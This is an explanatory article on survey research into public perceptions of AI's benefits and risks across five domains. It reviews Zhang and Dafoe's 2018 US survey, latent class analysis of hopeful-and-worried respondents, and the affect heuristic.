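# Public perceptions of AI's benefits and risks in the economy, international security, government, elections and existential threats

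## What do surveys mean by the benefits and risks of AI, and why these five domains?

Public perception of artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside the field know, expect, hope and fear about machines that do work once thought to need a human mind. Researchers have surveyed the public about AI for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies from 2014 to 2023.

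Many surveys ask whether AI in general will mostly help or mostly harm, and whether anyone should develop it. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a central flaw of the research, because respondents aren't told where or how anyone would use the AI. A person may welcome AI in a tax office but fear it on a battlefield. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked about AI's benefits and harms in five areas of society, here called domains: the economy, international security, state capacity, elections and existential threats. State capacity is a government's ability to plan, decide, deliver services and manage crises. An existential threat is a danger to the survival of humanity.

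Benefit perception is how much good a respondent expects from AI, and risk perception is how much harm they expect. Both are beliefs that may turn out to be wrong. For example, most people in a country could expect AI to destroy jobs without that happening. Experts on a technology often rank its dangers quite differently from the public.

Expectations still have consequences. Zhang cites referendums in which voters rejected nuclear power in Austria (1978) and Italy (2011) and chose to phase it out in Switzerland (2017), and European shoppers' refusal to buy genetically modified food. But Dreksler and colleagues stress that what people think about AI, how they feel about it and what they do about it may not match, and the great majority of the questions in their database cover only what people think.

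### Statements, scales and batteries

Researchers ask people how much they agree with statements, for instance that AI will bring strong economic growth to the country. Respondents answer on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"), with 4 as the midpoint, and researchers average the answers.

A number on this scale mixes several judgements. Somebody who picks 6 for "AI could threaten humanity" may think the event is likely, or unlikely but certainly possible. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, separated these judgements by asking how likely a problem was within ten years and, in another question, how important it was to manage. Agreement scales are quicker but don't make that distinction. They can also draw answers from people with no opinion. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's data, all 1,850 respondents have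 an answer to all ten statements, and some of those who chose 4, the midpoint, probably had no opinion. An earlier American survey by the same team let people leave statements blank, and those who did were more often older, female, less educated and less used to AI tools.

A battery is a set of survey statements that people answer on the same scale. Researchers prefer several statements to one because an odd reading of any single statement then affects the result less, and they often average the answers into one score. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's battery has one benefit statement and one risk statement for each of the five domains, and yields one average for benefits and another for risks. Researchers usually check such an average with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the answers to the different statements rise and fall together. It was 0.87 for the benefit statements and 0.83 for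 the risk statements. These values support averaging each set into one score per person, but they also suggest that the domains may be hard to tell apart, since people who expect good from AI in one domain tend to expect it in the others too.

### Who answers

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's respondents came from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires for a polling company, in this case Ipsos. The researchers set quotas for age, gender, region and education so that the sample would match the adult population of Germany on those traits, and it did, mostly to within about two percentage points of the official statistics. The weakness of a quota sample like this is that it excludes everyone outside the panel. Panel members may well be more at ease with digital technology than other people of the same age and education, and quotas on those traits don't correct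 for that.

In a probability sample, people are selected at random, and every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The classic method is to dial random telephone numbers. Because the selection is random, researchers can estimate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. In practice, many people refuse to take part. Two American telephone surveys discussed below had response rates of 26 and 39 per cent, and respondents to the second were 57 years old on average. YouGov, which fielded Zhang and Dafoe's survey, uses an approach somewhere between the two methods. It draws a random target sample of the adult population and then looks in its panel for people who resemble those in the target.

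Most of the surveys on the five domains use online panels, so the exact levels they report deserve some caution. Comparisons between two statements that the same people answered are more reliable, because a panel whose members like technology more than the public does will probably lean the same way on both economics and elections.

### Why benefit and risk need separate questions

It would be simpler to ask people whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. Researchers asked this about earlier technologies, and *Measuring risk/benefit perceptions of emerging technologies and their potential impact* (Binder, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2011) examined how well the question works. The paper used the two telephone surveys just mentioned, a national one from 2004 on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and one from 2009 on biofuels in a single farming state. Both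 surveys included the one-line question, with the answers "risks outweigh benefits", "about equal" and "benefits outweigh risks", as well as separate benefit and risk statements on a ten-point scale. Binder and colleagues averaged each person's answers to the benefit statements, subtracted the average for the risk statements, and compared the result with that person's answer to the one-line question.

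The two measures often gave conflicting results. Half of the people who had said that the risks of nanotechnology outweigh its benefits agreed more with the benefit statements than with the risk statements. For biofuels, which are more familiar, the figure was 17 per cent. Answers to the short question on biofuels did not clearly differ by party, but Democrats were clearly more favourable on the battery of statements.

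Binder and colleagues treat the mismatches as respondents' errors, which seems a little harsh. A person can fear one thing so much that it outweighs four mild advantages, or fear something the researchers left off the list. An average that gives every statement the same weight will miss both. They concede that a battery may measure attitudes to particular classes of benefit and risk rather than the overall verdict. But their case against the single question does not depend on the mismatches being errors. The order of the answers can change the result, and respondents must weigh many things at once, of which the bad ones come to mind more easily. Well over half of the respondents chose "about equal" for both technologies, an answer that covers very different states of mind.

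Suppose two respondents, Anna and Ben, rate how much they agree that AI will make the economy grow and that it will put many people out of work. Anna gives both statements a 6, and Ben gives both a 2. Subtracting one answer from the other gives each of them a score of zero, even though Anna expects an upheaval and Ben expects nothing much to happen. She might want both public investment in AI and better unemployment insurance, while he would see little point in either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measures benefits and risks separately because people may find AI both highly beneficial and highly risky, or neither. Bao and colleagues (2022) examined how common people like Anna are.

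### What researchers asked about older technologies

Researchers have collected separate ratings of risk and benefit since the late 1970s, when the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein began asking laypeople to rate hazards on numerical scales. This approach is known as the psychometric model of risk perception. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a survey of people in Germany and China, applies it to AI.

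A central question about nuclear power was whether people would accept it. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland by post three times, asking about their acceptance of nuclear power and about scenarios in which it supplies more or less of the country's electricity. The first survey was in autumn 2010 and the second in March 2011, immediately after the Fukushima accident. Acceptance fell only moderately, and people's earlier attitudes explained much of how they judged the scenarios afterwards. People's expectations about AI in a given domain may likewise depend more on settled attitudes than on the latest news from that domain.

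Surveys on gene technology largely asked whether people would accept genetically modified food and whether they trusted the scientists, regulators and companies behind it. According to Zhang and Dafoe, people who trusted scientists and regulators were more accepting, and those who distrusted the food industry were more opposed. They also cite a pooled analysis of 11 surveys on nanotechnology, in which the public saw more benefit than risk, although a large group was unsure.

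The nanotechnology statements that Binder and colleagues used most closely resemble the later questions about AI. The benefit statements covered medicine, national security, the environment, and better human bodies and minds. The risk statements covered lost jobs, an arms race, lost privacy, and tiny robots that copy themselves out of control. The list therefore already included the economy, international security and something close to an existential threat in 2004. In the biofuels survey, the researchers went further and sorted sixteen statements into four domains (environmental, economic, social or ethical, and political), with two benefits and two risks in each.

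### The five domains

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say only briefly where their domains come from. They drew on this older work, naming Binder and colleagues and Siegrist and Visschers, and on two studies of AI: Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report on American attitudes, and the 2022 study by Bao and colleagues. The ten statements, in paraphrase, are these:

| Domain | Benefit statement | Risk statement |
|---|---|---|
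| Economy | AI will bring the country strong growth | AI will probably put many people out of work |
| International security | AI will give the armed forces better defences and keep the nation safe | Military AI can start or widen a conflict that nobody intended, for want of human judgement |
| State capacity | AI will help governments plan ahead and handle crises | As AI makes more of the decisions, people risk losing control over their lives |
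| Elections | AI helps parties communicate with voters | AI will make parties better at manipulating voters |
| Existential threats | AI will help humanity deal with threats to its survival | AI that nobody keeps in check could itself threaten humanity |

The list of domains grew in stages. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024), the American study in which people could leave statements blank, used three benefit statements (growth, government planning, defence) and three risk statements (jobs, military escalation, human survival). Only the economy and the military had both a benefit and a risk. The German survey of February 2025 added a risk for government, a benefit for human survival, and one of each for elections. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch left out the military pair in their nine-country survey of January 2026, which was about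 support for military AI, and kept the other four pairs.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* divides society differently. It starts from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of social systems, which include the economy, law, science, politics, religion and education, and presents 71 short scenarios. Medicine and privacy, which appear both in the nanotechnology battery and among the 13 problems in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, are not among the five domains. The five domains lean towards politics, as one might expect from researchers who study political communication. They also concern society far more than the respondent's own life, and no statement is about losing one's own job. This may matter less than it seems, because ratings of personal and societal risk in the German-Chinese survey were so similar that the researchers dropped societal risk from their analysis.

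A more serious limit is that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch designed the battery to measure general attitudes to AI, to help explain who would join a citizens' discussion moderated by AI. For that purpose, it is enough to average the five benefits and average the five risks. Anyone who looks at a single domain has only one sentence about its benefits and one about its risks.

Some pairs also match less closely than others. The election statements match well, since both are about what parties can do with voters. In state capacity, the benefit statement is about governments, while the risk statement is about anybody's life. The researchers had used the same risk statement in their American experiment of June 2024 to measure a sense of personal loss of control. The last pair is similarly uneven, because the benefit is AI's help against any existential threat, such as a pandemic, while the risk is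 AI itself.

### The risk-benefit gap

To compare domains it helps to have one figure for each. The risk-benefit gap is the mean agreement with a domain's risk statement minus the mean agreement with its benefit statement:

gap = mean risk agreement − mean benefit agreement

On a 7-point scale it can run from −6 to +6. If respondents average 5.0 on the risk statement and 4.2 on the benefit statement, the gap is 0.8, and a positive figure always means that risk is ahead. (Binder and colleagues subtract the other way round, so that a positive figure in their work is good news for the technology.)

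The gap has the weakness that Anna and Ben illustrate, so it needs to be reported with the two means. A gap of 0.8 could come from means of 6.0 and 5.2, where the public expects a great deal of both benefit and harm, or from means of 3.0 and 2.2, where it doubts both. The gap also doesn't measure how much harm people expect on balance, because it compares agreement with two statements, and some statements are easier to agree with. Four of the five benefit statements use "will", while the risk statements use "could" for unchecked AI threatening humanity and "can" for military AI leading to escalation. A cautious person who expects equal amounts of good and harm may still agree more readily with "could" or "can" than with "will", so part of a positive gap in those two domains may come only from the wording.

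## What did Zhang and Dafoe find in 2018?

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults in one of the two studies of AI from which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch took their domains. YouGov collected the answers online between 6 and 14 June 2018, and Zhang and Dafoe published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2019. YouGov matched its panel members to the target sample on gender, age, race and education, and then weighted the answers, partly to make them also reflect the vote in the 2016 presidential election.

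Research on public opinion about AI was still new, and the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford chose breadth over depth in its survey. Respondents answered questions about jobs, an arms race with China, machines that outperform people at most work, and their trust in some twenty organisations. Half finished within 13 minutes, so no subject got much time. The researchers had registered nearly all of their analysis in advance, which keeps people from searching the data for striking results afterwards, but they call their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

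The survey also took place more than four years before ChatGPT was released. At the time, most respondents asked to identify products that use AI did not pick Google Translate.

### Support for developing AI

Zhang and Dafoe first defined AI for respondents as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence, and that can do so without explicit human instructions. Each respondent also saw five current uses of AI, chosen at random from a list of 14, and then said how much they supported or opposed the development of AI.

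Forty-one per cent of respondents supported developing AI, though fewer than a third of those supporters did so strongly, and 22 per cent opposed it. Another 28 per cent neither supported nor opposed it, and 10 per cent did not know. The list of uses may have raised support a little, because it included translation, spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis but not weapons. The uses on the list that would bother respondents most were probably identifying people from their photos and predicting what they will buy.

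Two other American polls from the time found more positive views of AI. Morning Consult found in 2017 that 51 per cent supported further AI research and 31 per cent opposed it. In a 2018 poll by Northeastern University and Gallup, 77 per cent expected AI to have a mostly or very positive effect on how people work and live over the next ten years, and 23 per cent expected a negative one. Those last two figures add up to 100, so they include no neutral or unsure respondents, who made up more than a third of Zhang and Dafoe's sample. The gap between the 77 per cent and Zhang and Dafoe's 41 per cent may therefore come partly from the answer options and partly from the questions, since one asked whether people expected good effects and the other whether they supported developing AI.

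Support varied a good deal between groups:

| Group | Support | Comparison group | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year college degree | 57% | High school or less | 29% |
| Household income above $100,000 | 59% | Below $30,000 | 33% |
| Experience of computer science or programming | 58% | No such experience | 31% |
| Men | 47% | Women | 35% |

These traits overlap, since programmers tend to have degrees and good incomes. Zhang and Dafoe therefore used multiple regression, a method that estimates the difference one trait makes while holding the others constant. Computing experience had the largest effect, 0.30 standard deviations, even though the category included anyone who had taken a single college course in computer science. A degree in computing or engineering added almost nothing to that. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans (0.20), college graduates more than people with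 high school or less (0.18), and men more than women (0.17). High earners, adults under 38 and people without a religion also tended to be more supportive.

One explanation Zhang and Dafoe offer is that women, low earners and people with little education more often hold jobs that machines could take over. This explanation is plausible for those groups, but the survey did not test the idea, and it would not explain why Democrats were more supportive of AI than Republicans with the same income and education.

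### Careful management

To compare their results with Europe's, Zhang and Dafoe reused a statement from a 2017 Eurobarometer, one of the European Union's regular opinion surveys: "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management." They randomly assigned respondents to read the statement about AI and robots, AI alone, or robots alone. The wording made no detectable difference. Across the three versions, 82 per cent agreed and 6 per cent disagreed. For AI alone, 84 per cent agreed.

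In the EU, 88 per cent had agreed and 7 per cent had disagreed. Of the 28 EU countries, only Romania and Hungary had lower agreement than the United States. Agreement was lower in the United States than in the EU as a whole because more Americans were undecided, with 12 per cent answering "don't know" against 5 per cent of Europeans. Among people who gave an opinion, about 93 per cent agreed in both places.

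It is hard to tell what respondents meant by agreeing that AI needs careful management. Few people would deny that a powerful technology does, and the statement doesn't specify who should manage AI or how strictly, so people who want a ban and people who want light safety standards can both agree with it. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues concede in a footnote to *Preliminary Survey Results* (2023) that the question invites agreement, but argue that it is more useful for tracking change because the wording stays the same. When they repeated it in early 2023, 91 per cent of Americans agreed, and the share who "totally" agreed had risen from 52 to 71 per cent.

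### Thirteen governance challenges

The part of the survey closest to the five domains is a set of 13 "governance challenges", problems with AI that governments and technology companies might have to deal with. Each respondent saw five, chosen at random and shown one at a time in random order. Each challenge had a title and a short description. For example, the title of the unemployment challenge was about guaranteeing a good standard of living for people who lose their jobs to automation. Its description mentioned truckers, factory workers, financial analysts and lawyers as people whose work AI might do.

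After reading each description, respondents judged how likely the challenge was to affect large numbers of people in the United States within ten years, how likely it was to do so around the world, and how important it was for companies and governments to manage it carefully. For likelihood, they chose among seven answers, each with a probability range. Zhang and Dafoe converted each answer to a single figure (70 per cent for "somewhat likely: 60–80% chance") and averaged the figures. The importance scale ran from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important").

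Between 738 and 807 people judged each challenge. The challenges were assigned at random, so the groups should be similar, and it is fair to compare their averages.

| Challenge | Likelihood, US | Likelihood, world | Importance (0–3) | Closest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 69% | 71% | 2.56 | State capacity, loosely |
| Digital manipulation | 69% | 71% | 2.53 | Elections, loosely |
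| Data privacy | 67% | 69% | 2.62 | None |
| Cyber attacks | 66% | 69% | 2.59 | International security, loosely |
| Technological unemployment | 62% | 65% | 2.50 | Economy |
| Autonomous vehicles | 62% | 61% | 2.56 | None |
| Disease diagnosis | 60% | 63% | 2.52 | None |
| Value alignment | 60% | 64% | 2.55 | None |
| US–China arms race | 60% | 63% | 2.52 | International security |
| Hiring bias | 60% | 62% | 2.54 | Economy, loosely |
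| Criminal justice bias | 56% | 58% | 2.53 | State capacity |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 58% | 2.47 | Existential threats |
| Autonomous weapons | 55% | 62% | 2.58 | International security |

Zhang and Dafoe did not sort the challenges into domains. The last column matches their descriptions with statements that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch wrote later, and several matches are rough. The item on digital manipulation is about fake and harmful content online and doesn't mention parties or voters. Surveillance covers companies and employers as well as governments, and cyber attacks can hit a private person as well as a power grid. Hiring bias is part of the economy, but it is about fairness rather than growth or the number of jobs. Value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, is close to the idea of uncontrolled AI, but the only harm in its description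 is physical injury to people, which is far from a threat to humanity.

The four highest-ranked challenges are surveillance, digital manipulation, data privacy and cyber attacks. Three of them fit a domain only loosely and data privacy fits none, so the clearest result has little bearing on the five domains. Among the challenges that fit well, unemployment ranks highest at 62 per cent and autonomous weapons lowest at 55 per cent for the United States. Each average is based on about 750 answers, so differences of two or three points may well be due to chance.

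Respondents thought nearly all the challenges were slightly more likely to affect people around the world than people in the United States. The exceptions were data privacy and autonomous vehicles, which showed no clear difference. The gap was widest for autonomous weapons, at 7.6 percentage points, perhaps because Americans expected such weapons to be used elsewhere.

### How far to trust the ranking

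The percentages are poor forecasts. Respondents gave, on average, a 55 per cent chance that critical AI failures would affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. They had just read that some people fear such failures could kill a tenth of humanity or more. Discussing a similar question about global risks, Zhang and Dafoe warn that respondents may have clustered around the middle answer, 40 to 60 per cent, and that the likelihoods have no literal meaning. The order of the challenges is safer to use than the percentages.

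Respondents rated value alignment as more important to manage than critical failures (2.55 against 2.47), even though the description of critical failures involved vastly more deaths. The researchers suggest that people gave critical failures a lower score because they thought such a disaster was less likely. If so, the importance scores don't measure only how bad people think each harm would be.

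The descriptions may also have shaped the order. Respondents read that governments, private groups and individuals had already used AI to manipulate internet users, but only that "some worry" about critical failures. Three descriptions mentioned a possible advantage: AI might make less biased decisions than humans in hiring and in criminal justice, and autonomous weapons might spare human soldiers. Two of those three challenges ranked near the bottom for the United States. The criminal justice description also mistakenly referred to "hiring decisions". Some titles named a remedy instead of a problem, so a respondent who thought a ban on autonomous weapons was likely to affect many people could have meant the weapons or the ban.

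News coverage may also have influenced people's answers. The survey went out in June 2018. In April, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had testified to Congress about the leak of users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which announced its closure in May. Zhang and Dafoe note that the media were widely covering all four of the top challenges at the time.

Importance scores depended more on who was answering than on the challenge. Data privacy, which scored highest, was only 0.15 points above critical failures, which scored lowest, on the four-point scale. In the researchers' regression, people aged 73 and over rated importance 0.44 points higher than people under 38, and those with a degree in computing or engineering rated it 0.35 points lower than those without. About 85 per cent of the oldest group called each challenge very important, compared with 40 per cent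 of the youngest. This is an early sign that a person's general outlook on AI affects how they see every risk. Likelihood ratings varied more between challenges, with 14 points between the highest and lowest.

A larger limit is that all 13 challenges are harms. Respondents did not rate how likely AI was to catch criminals, prevent wars or make companies more productive, so the results rank only risks. A domain could rank high even if people expected AI to do more good than harm there. For example, respondents gave a 60 per cent chance that the accuracy and transparency of AI disease diagnosis would become a challenge for many people, but they were not asked how many lives they expected it to save. Respondents were asked elsewhere whether AI would create more jobs than it eliminates and whether the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be good or bad, but they were not asked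 to weigh benefits against harms in each domain.

### Trust in those who build and manage AI

In two further questions, respondents rated their confidence in various organisations to develop AI in the public's best interests and to manage its development and use. For each question, they rated five organisations picked at random from a list. The two lists differed somewhat because some organisations, such as the armed forces, made sense only as developers.

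Respondents had the most confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI, with 50 and 49 per cent expressing at least "a fair amount" of confidence. Technology companies as a group followed at 44 per cent. Facebook came last at 19 per cent, and 41 per cent of respondents had no confidence in it at all. The Cambridge Analytica scandal alone doesn't explain this result, since Facebook had also done badly in a pilot survey Zhang and Dafoe ran in July 2017, before the scandal broke.

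About four in ten respondents had confidence in technology companies to manage AI, but only about a quarter had confidence in the federal government. People wanted careful management but had little faith in the body most able to impose it. Scientific associations and the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organisations, scored about as well as the technology companies. But around a fifth of respondents had no opinion on them, and most of the others probably knew little beyond the short explanation shown on screen. In the list of developers, the survey described OpenAI as a non-profit that seeks to develop safe AI. Nine months later, OpenAI announced that it was becoming a "capped-profit" company.

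Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in companies, governments or international bodies did not predict support for developing AI, whereas trust is linked to acceptance of genetically modified food. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and they measured only whether people expected an organisation to act in the public interest, not whether they thought it competent or honest. The low confidence they found has held up better than most figures from 2018. In their 2025 review, Dreksler and colleagues still find that people support regulating AI but often have only low to middling trust in companies or governments to do it well.

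## Can the same person expect great benefit and great harm?

Zhang and Dafoe's thirteen challenges were all harms, but researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison also asked about benefits. YouGov put their questions to 2,700 American adults online in February and March 2020, again matching the sample to the population. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers question by question. *Whose AI?* (Bao, Krause and colleagues, 2022) uses the same data to examine which combinations of hope and fear occur in the same person.

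In the central question, respondents rated how likely AI was to bring about each of five good and five bad outcomes. The seven possible answers were "not at all likely", "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat likely", "likely", "very likely" and "certain".

| AI will... | Kind | "Likely" or above | "Somewhat likely" or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| displace workers by automating their jobs | Harm | 65% | 89% |
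| give some people too much power | Harm | 65% | 87% |
| threaten personal liberties | Harm | 50% | 79% |
| worsen inequalities in society | Harm | 40% | 69% |
| change what it means to be human | Harm | 39% | 63% |
| help fight terrorism | Benefit | 37% | 73% |
| improve people's health | Benefit | 35% | 69% |
| increase national security | Benefit | 34% | 68% |
| strengthen the US economy | Benefit | 25% | 59% |
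| reduce bias in human decisions | Benefit | 23% | 51% |

More people rated each harm "likely" or higher than rated any benefit that way. But "somewhat likely", the middle answer, isn't neutral, because the three answers below it all mean that the outcome isn't likely. If it counts as a yes, most Americans expected AI to strengthen the economy, and more expected it to help against terrorism than expected two of the harms. On either count, many more people expected job losses than economic growth.

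The economy is the only one of the five domains with both a benefit and a harm on this list. Security has two benefits but no harm such as an accidental war, and none of the ten outcomes is about elections or human survival. The threat to personal liberties is similar to losing control over one's life, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch later used as their risk for state capacity. The 34 per cent who thought AI likely to increase national security and the 50 per cent who thought it likely to threaten liberties therefore belong to different domains. The two figures are consistent with a trade-off in which the state becomes safer and its citizens less free, but we can infer little from them about whether people expected AI to make war more or less likely.

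Elections did come up in another question, which asked how much ten possible uses of AI worried people. The largest share, 56 per cent, were "concerned" or "very concerned" about foreign countries using AI-based algorithms to spread false information about candidates. Misleading posts on social media followed at 55 per cent, businesses replacing workers in manufacturing and services at 53, and police classifying citizens as potential criminals at 50. Fewer people worried about the government collecting data on all Americans to find potential terrorists (42 per cent) or employers screening job candidates (41 per cent). The item about candidates combines AI with foreign interference, and two thirds of respondents were at least somewhat aware that Russian agents had used automated accounts to spread misinformation in the United States, so some of the concern was probably about Russia. Respondents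 were also not asked whether AI might benefit elections.

### The same people or different people?

These percentages don't show whether the people who expected growth also expected job losses. On two cruder questions about democratic society, 76 per cent of respondents thought AI would be at least somewhat risky, and 65 per cent thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial. These add up to 141 per cent, so at least 41 per cent of respondents must have given both answers.

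That is a lot of people, but "somewhat" is a mild word. Only 33 per cent thought AI would be mostly or very risky for democratic society, and only 19 per cent thought it would be mostly or very beneficial. Those two groups could have no members in common. To find out how many people strongly expect both benefit and harm, researchers need to look at each respondent's full set of answers.

### How latent class analysis works

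Bao and colleagues did this with latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into a few groups by their pattern of answers. The groups are "latent" because nobody observes them directly. The researcher assumes they exist and uses the answers to estimate each group's size and how its members tend to respond.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, set out the model for a similar study. In slightly simpler notation, the probability that a randomly chosen person gives the pattern of answers y is

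P(y) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ P(yⱼ | k)

Here πₖ is the share of the population in class k, and P(yⱼ | k) is the probability that a member of class k gives the answer yⱼ to question j. The product Πⱼ multiplies these probabilities over all questions, and the sum Σₖ adds the results for all classes, each weighted by πₖ.

Multiplying is only correct if the answers are unrelated within a class, an assumption known as local independence. Across the whole population, people who expect growth may also tend to expect better security, but in the model the classes fully explain that link. Once we know someone's class, knowing their answer about growth should not help us predict their answer about security.

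This invented example has two classes and three yes-or-no questions. The last three columns show the probability that a member of each class says yes to each question.

| Invented class | Share of population | AI will cost jobs | AI will bring growth | AI will improve security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 60% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Hopeful and worried | 40% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If Clara says yes to all three questions, the weighted product is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0108 for the worried class and 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.2016 for the other class. The probability that she belongs to the other class is its share of the total, 0.2016 ÷ (0.0108 + 0.2016), or about 95 per cent. Her answer about jobs made no difference, because both classes are equally likely to say yes to it.

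If Clara had said no on security, the two products would have been 0.0432 and 0.0504, and the probability only 54 per cent. The researcher would probably still count her as hopeful and worried, but that classification would be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

In a real survey, the class sizes and answer probabilities are unknown too. A computer program starts with random guesses for both, calculates how likely each respondent is to belong to each class, revises the guesses, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The researcher chooses the number of classes, usually by comparing how well models with different numbers of classes fit the data, with a penalty for complexity, and by judging whether the classes make sense.

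Choosing the number of classes takes some judgement. Rafe and colleagues analysed the answers of 5,255 Americans to a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024. Their main measure of fit was still improving at seven classes, the most they tried. They settled on four because the improvement had slowed by then and a fifth class would have left one group with only 1.5 per cent of the sample. Within the four classes, answers to 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were still related in ways the classes don't explain, which violates the model's assumption of local independence. The researchers attribute this largely to the questions sharing the same answer format, and they kept the four classes.

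Researchers also choose the names of the groups, and they can use the same name for different groups. Rafe and colleagues call their least concerned class "ambivalent", although its members were the most excited about AI. Bao and colleagues use the word for people who expect both great benefit and great harm. Rafe and colleagues could hardly have found such a group in the Pew data, because six of the nine questions were about specific worries and none was about a specific benefit.

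### Five groups of Americans

Bao and colleagues found five classes. Rafe and colleagues quote their sizes to one decimal place:

| Class | Share | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 33.3% | Low | High |
| Ambivalent | 28.5% | High | High |
| Tepid | 24.0% | Slightly greater than the harm | Slightly less than the benefit |
| Ambiguous | 7.5% | Moderate | Moderate |
| Indifferent | 6.6% | Low | Low |

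The same person can expect both great benefit and great harm from AI, and more than a quarter of Americans did. Anna, the invented respondent who expects both growth and mass unemployment, belongs to this group. Ben, who expects little of either, belongs to the smallest class.

The classes differed little in demographics, but they did differ in news habits. In a dissertation that builds on the survey, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) reports that people who paid similar attention to political and science news tended to be more ambivalent, while those who followed politics much more closely than science tended to be more negative. Science news may make people aware of benefits that political coverage leaves out, but people who already see two sides to AI may just as well read more widely. The negative and ambivalent classes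 also strongly agreed that the public should have a say in how science and technology develop. The ambiguous and indifferent classes agreed less, and they included more members of minorities whom AI harms disproportionately.

No class expected high benefits and low harm. Bao suggests that people give more weight to bad prospects than good ones, and that thinking of AI's benefits probably also brings its risks to mind. The outcomes the survey asked about may also be part of the reason. Nearly nine in ten respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to displace workers, and almost as many said the same about it giving some people too much power. A purely positive respondent would have had to reject predictions that nearly everyone accepted, including many people who like AI.

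Bao later asked AI researchers at American institutions about the same ten outcomes, and used eight of the outcomes to sort 2,199 respondents into classes. This time there was a supportive class, with high benefits and low risks, which made up 23 per cent of the sample. Another 41 per cent were ambivalent and 21 per cent negative. Even the supportive researchers gave job losses a middling likelihood. The researchers as a whole rated job losses about as likely as the public had (5.0 against 5.1 on the seven-point scale), but thought it much more likely that AI would strengthen the economy (5.2 against 3.7). Only 8 per cent of the researchers Bao contacted took part, and they answered two years after the public, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the researchers seem to have differed from the public mainly in how much good they expected.

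### The affect heuristic

An influential theory in psychology predicts that people like Anna are uncommon. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000) argued in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people often judge a technology by whether it gives them a good or bad feeling. This mental shortcut is called the "affect heuristic", after the psychological term for such a feeling. Somebody who likes nuclear power tends to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and somebody who dislikes it tends to do the reverse, even though a technology can easily be both useful and dangerous.

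Two experiments tested this. In the first, some participants had to answer under time pressure, and their ratings of risk and benefit were more strongly opposed than other participants' ratings, as would be expected if the feeling comes first and careful thought later weakens its influence. In the second, participants read about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. This often shifted their judgement of the other in the opposite direction, although they had learned nothing new about it.

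If a single feeling governed how people judge AI, most would be either positive or negative. The negative class fits this prediction well, but there is no matching positive class. The tepid class rates benefits only slightly above risks. The ambivalent, ambiguous and indifferent classes, which together make up 43 per cent of the sample, don't fit because their members rate benefit and harm at similar levels. Among the AI researchers, the supportive and negative classes both fit, but together they make up only 44 per cent.

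Comparing classes is a rough test of the theory, because the theory describes a tendency. A person can rate both benefit and risk highly and still lower one rating a little when the other rises. But that tendency was very weak among the AI researchers. The benefit they expected accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the risk they expected, and once Bao took age, politics, news habits and profession into account, the remaining link was too small to distinguish from chance.

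The public's answers to other questions in the 2020 survey also suggest that people can expect both benefit and harm from AI. Of those who answered at least six of nine factual questions about AI correctly, 36 per cent thought AI mostly or very risky for democratic society and 20 per cent thought it mostly or very beneficial. Among those with three or fewer correct answers, the figures were 30 and 14 per cent. The differences are small, but both percentages rise with knowledge. If the answers reflected only a general good or bad feeling about AI, one percentage should rise as the other falls. College graduates were also more likely than people with a high school education or less to support AI (58 against 35 per cent) and to expect unintended consequences (82 against 57 per cent).

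These results don't refute the affect heuristic. Some people habitually choose high answers and others low ones, whatever the question, which makes ratings of risk and benefit rise and fall together and could hide a real inverse relationship between them. The 2020 respondents also rated only one technology, whereas Finucane and colleagues wanted to explain why people see some technologies as good and safe and others as useless and dangerous. Researchers can look for the same pattern across applications of AI, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) analyses its ratings both by person and by topic. Still, the 2020 survey rules out the assumption that a person who expects great harm from AI must expect little good from it.

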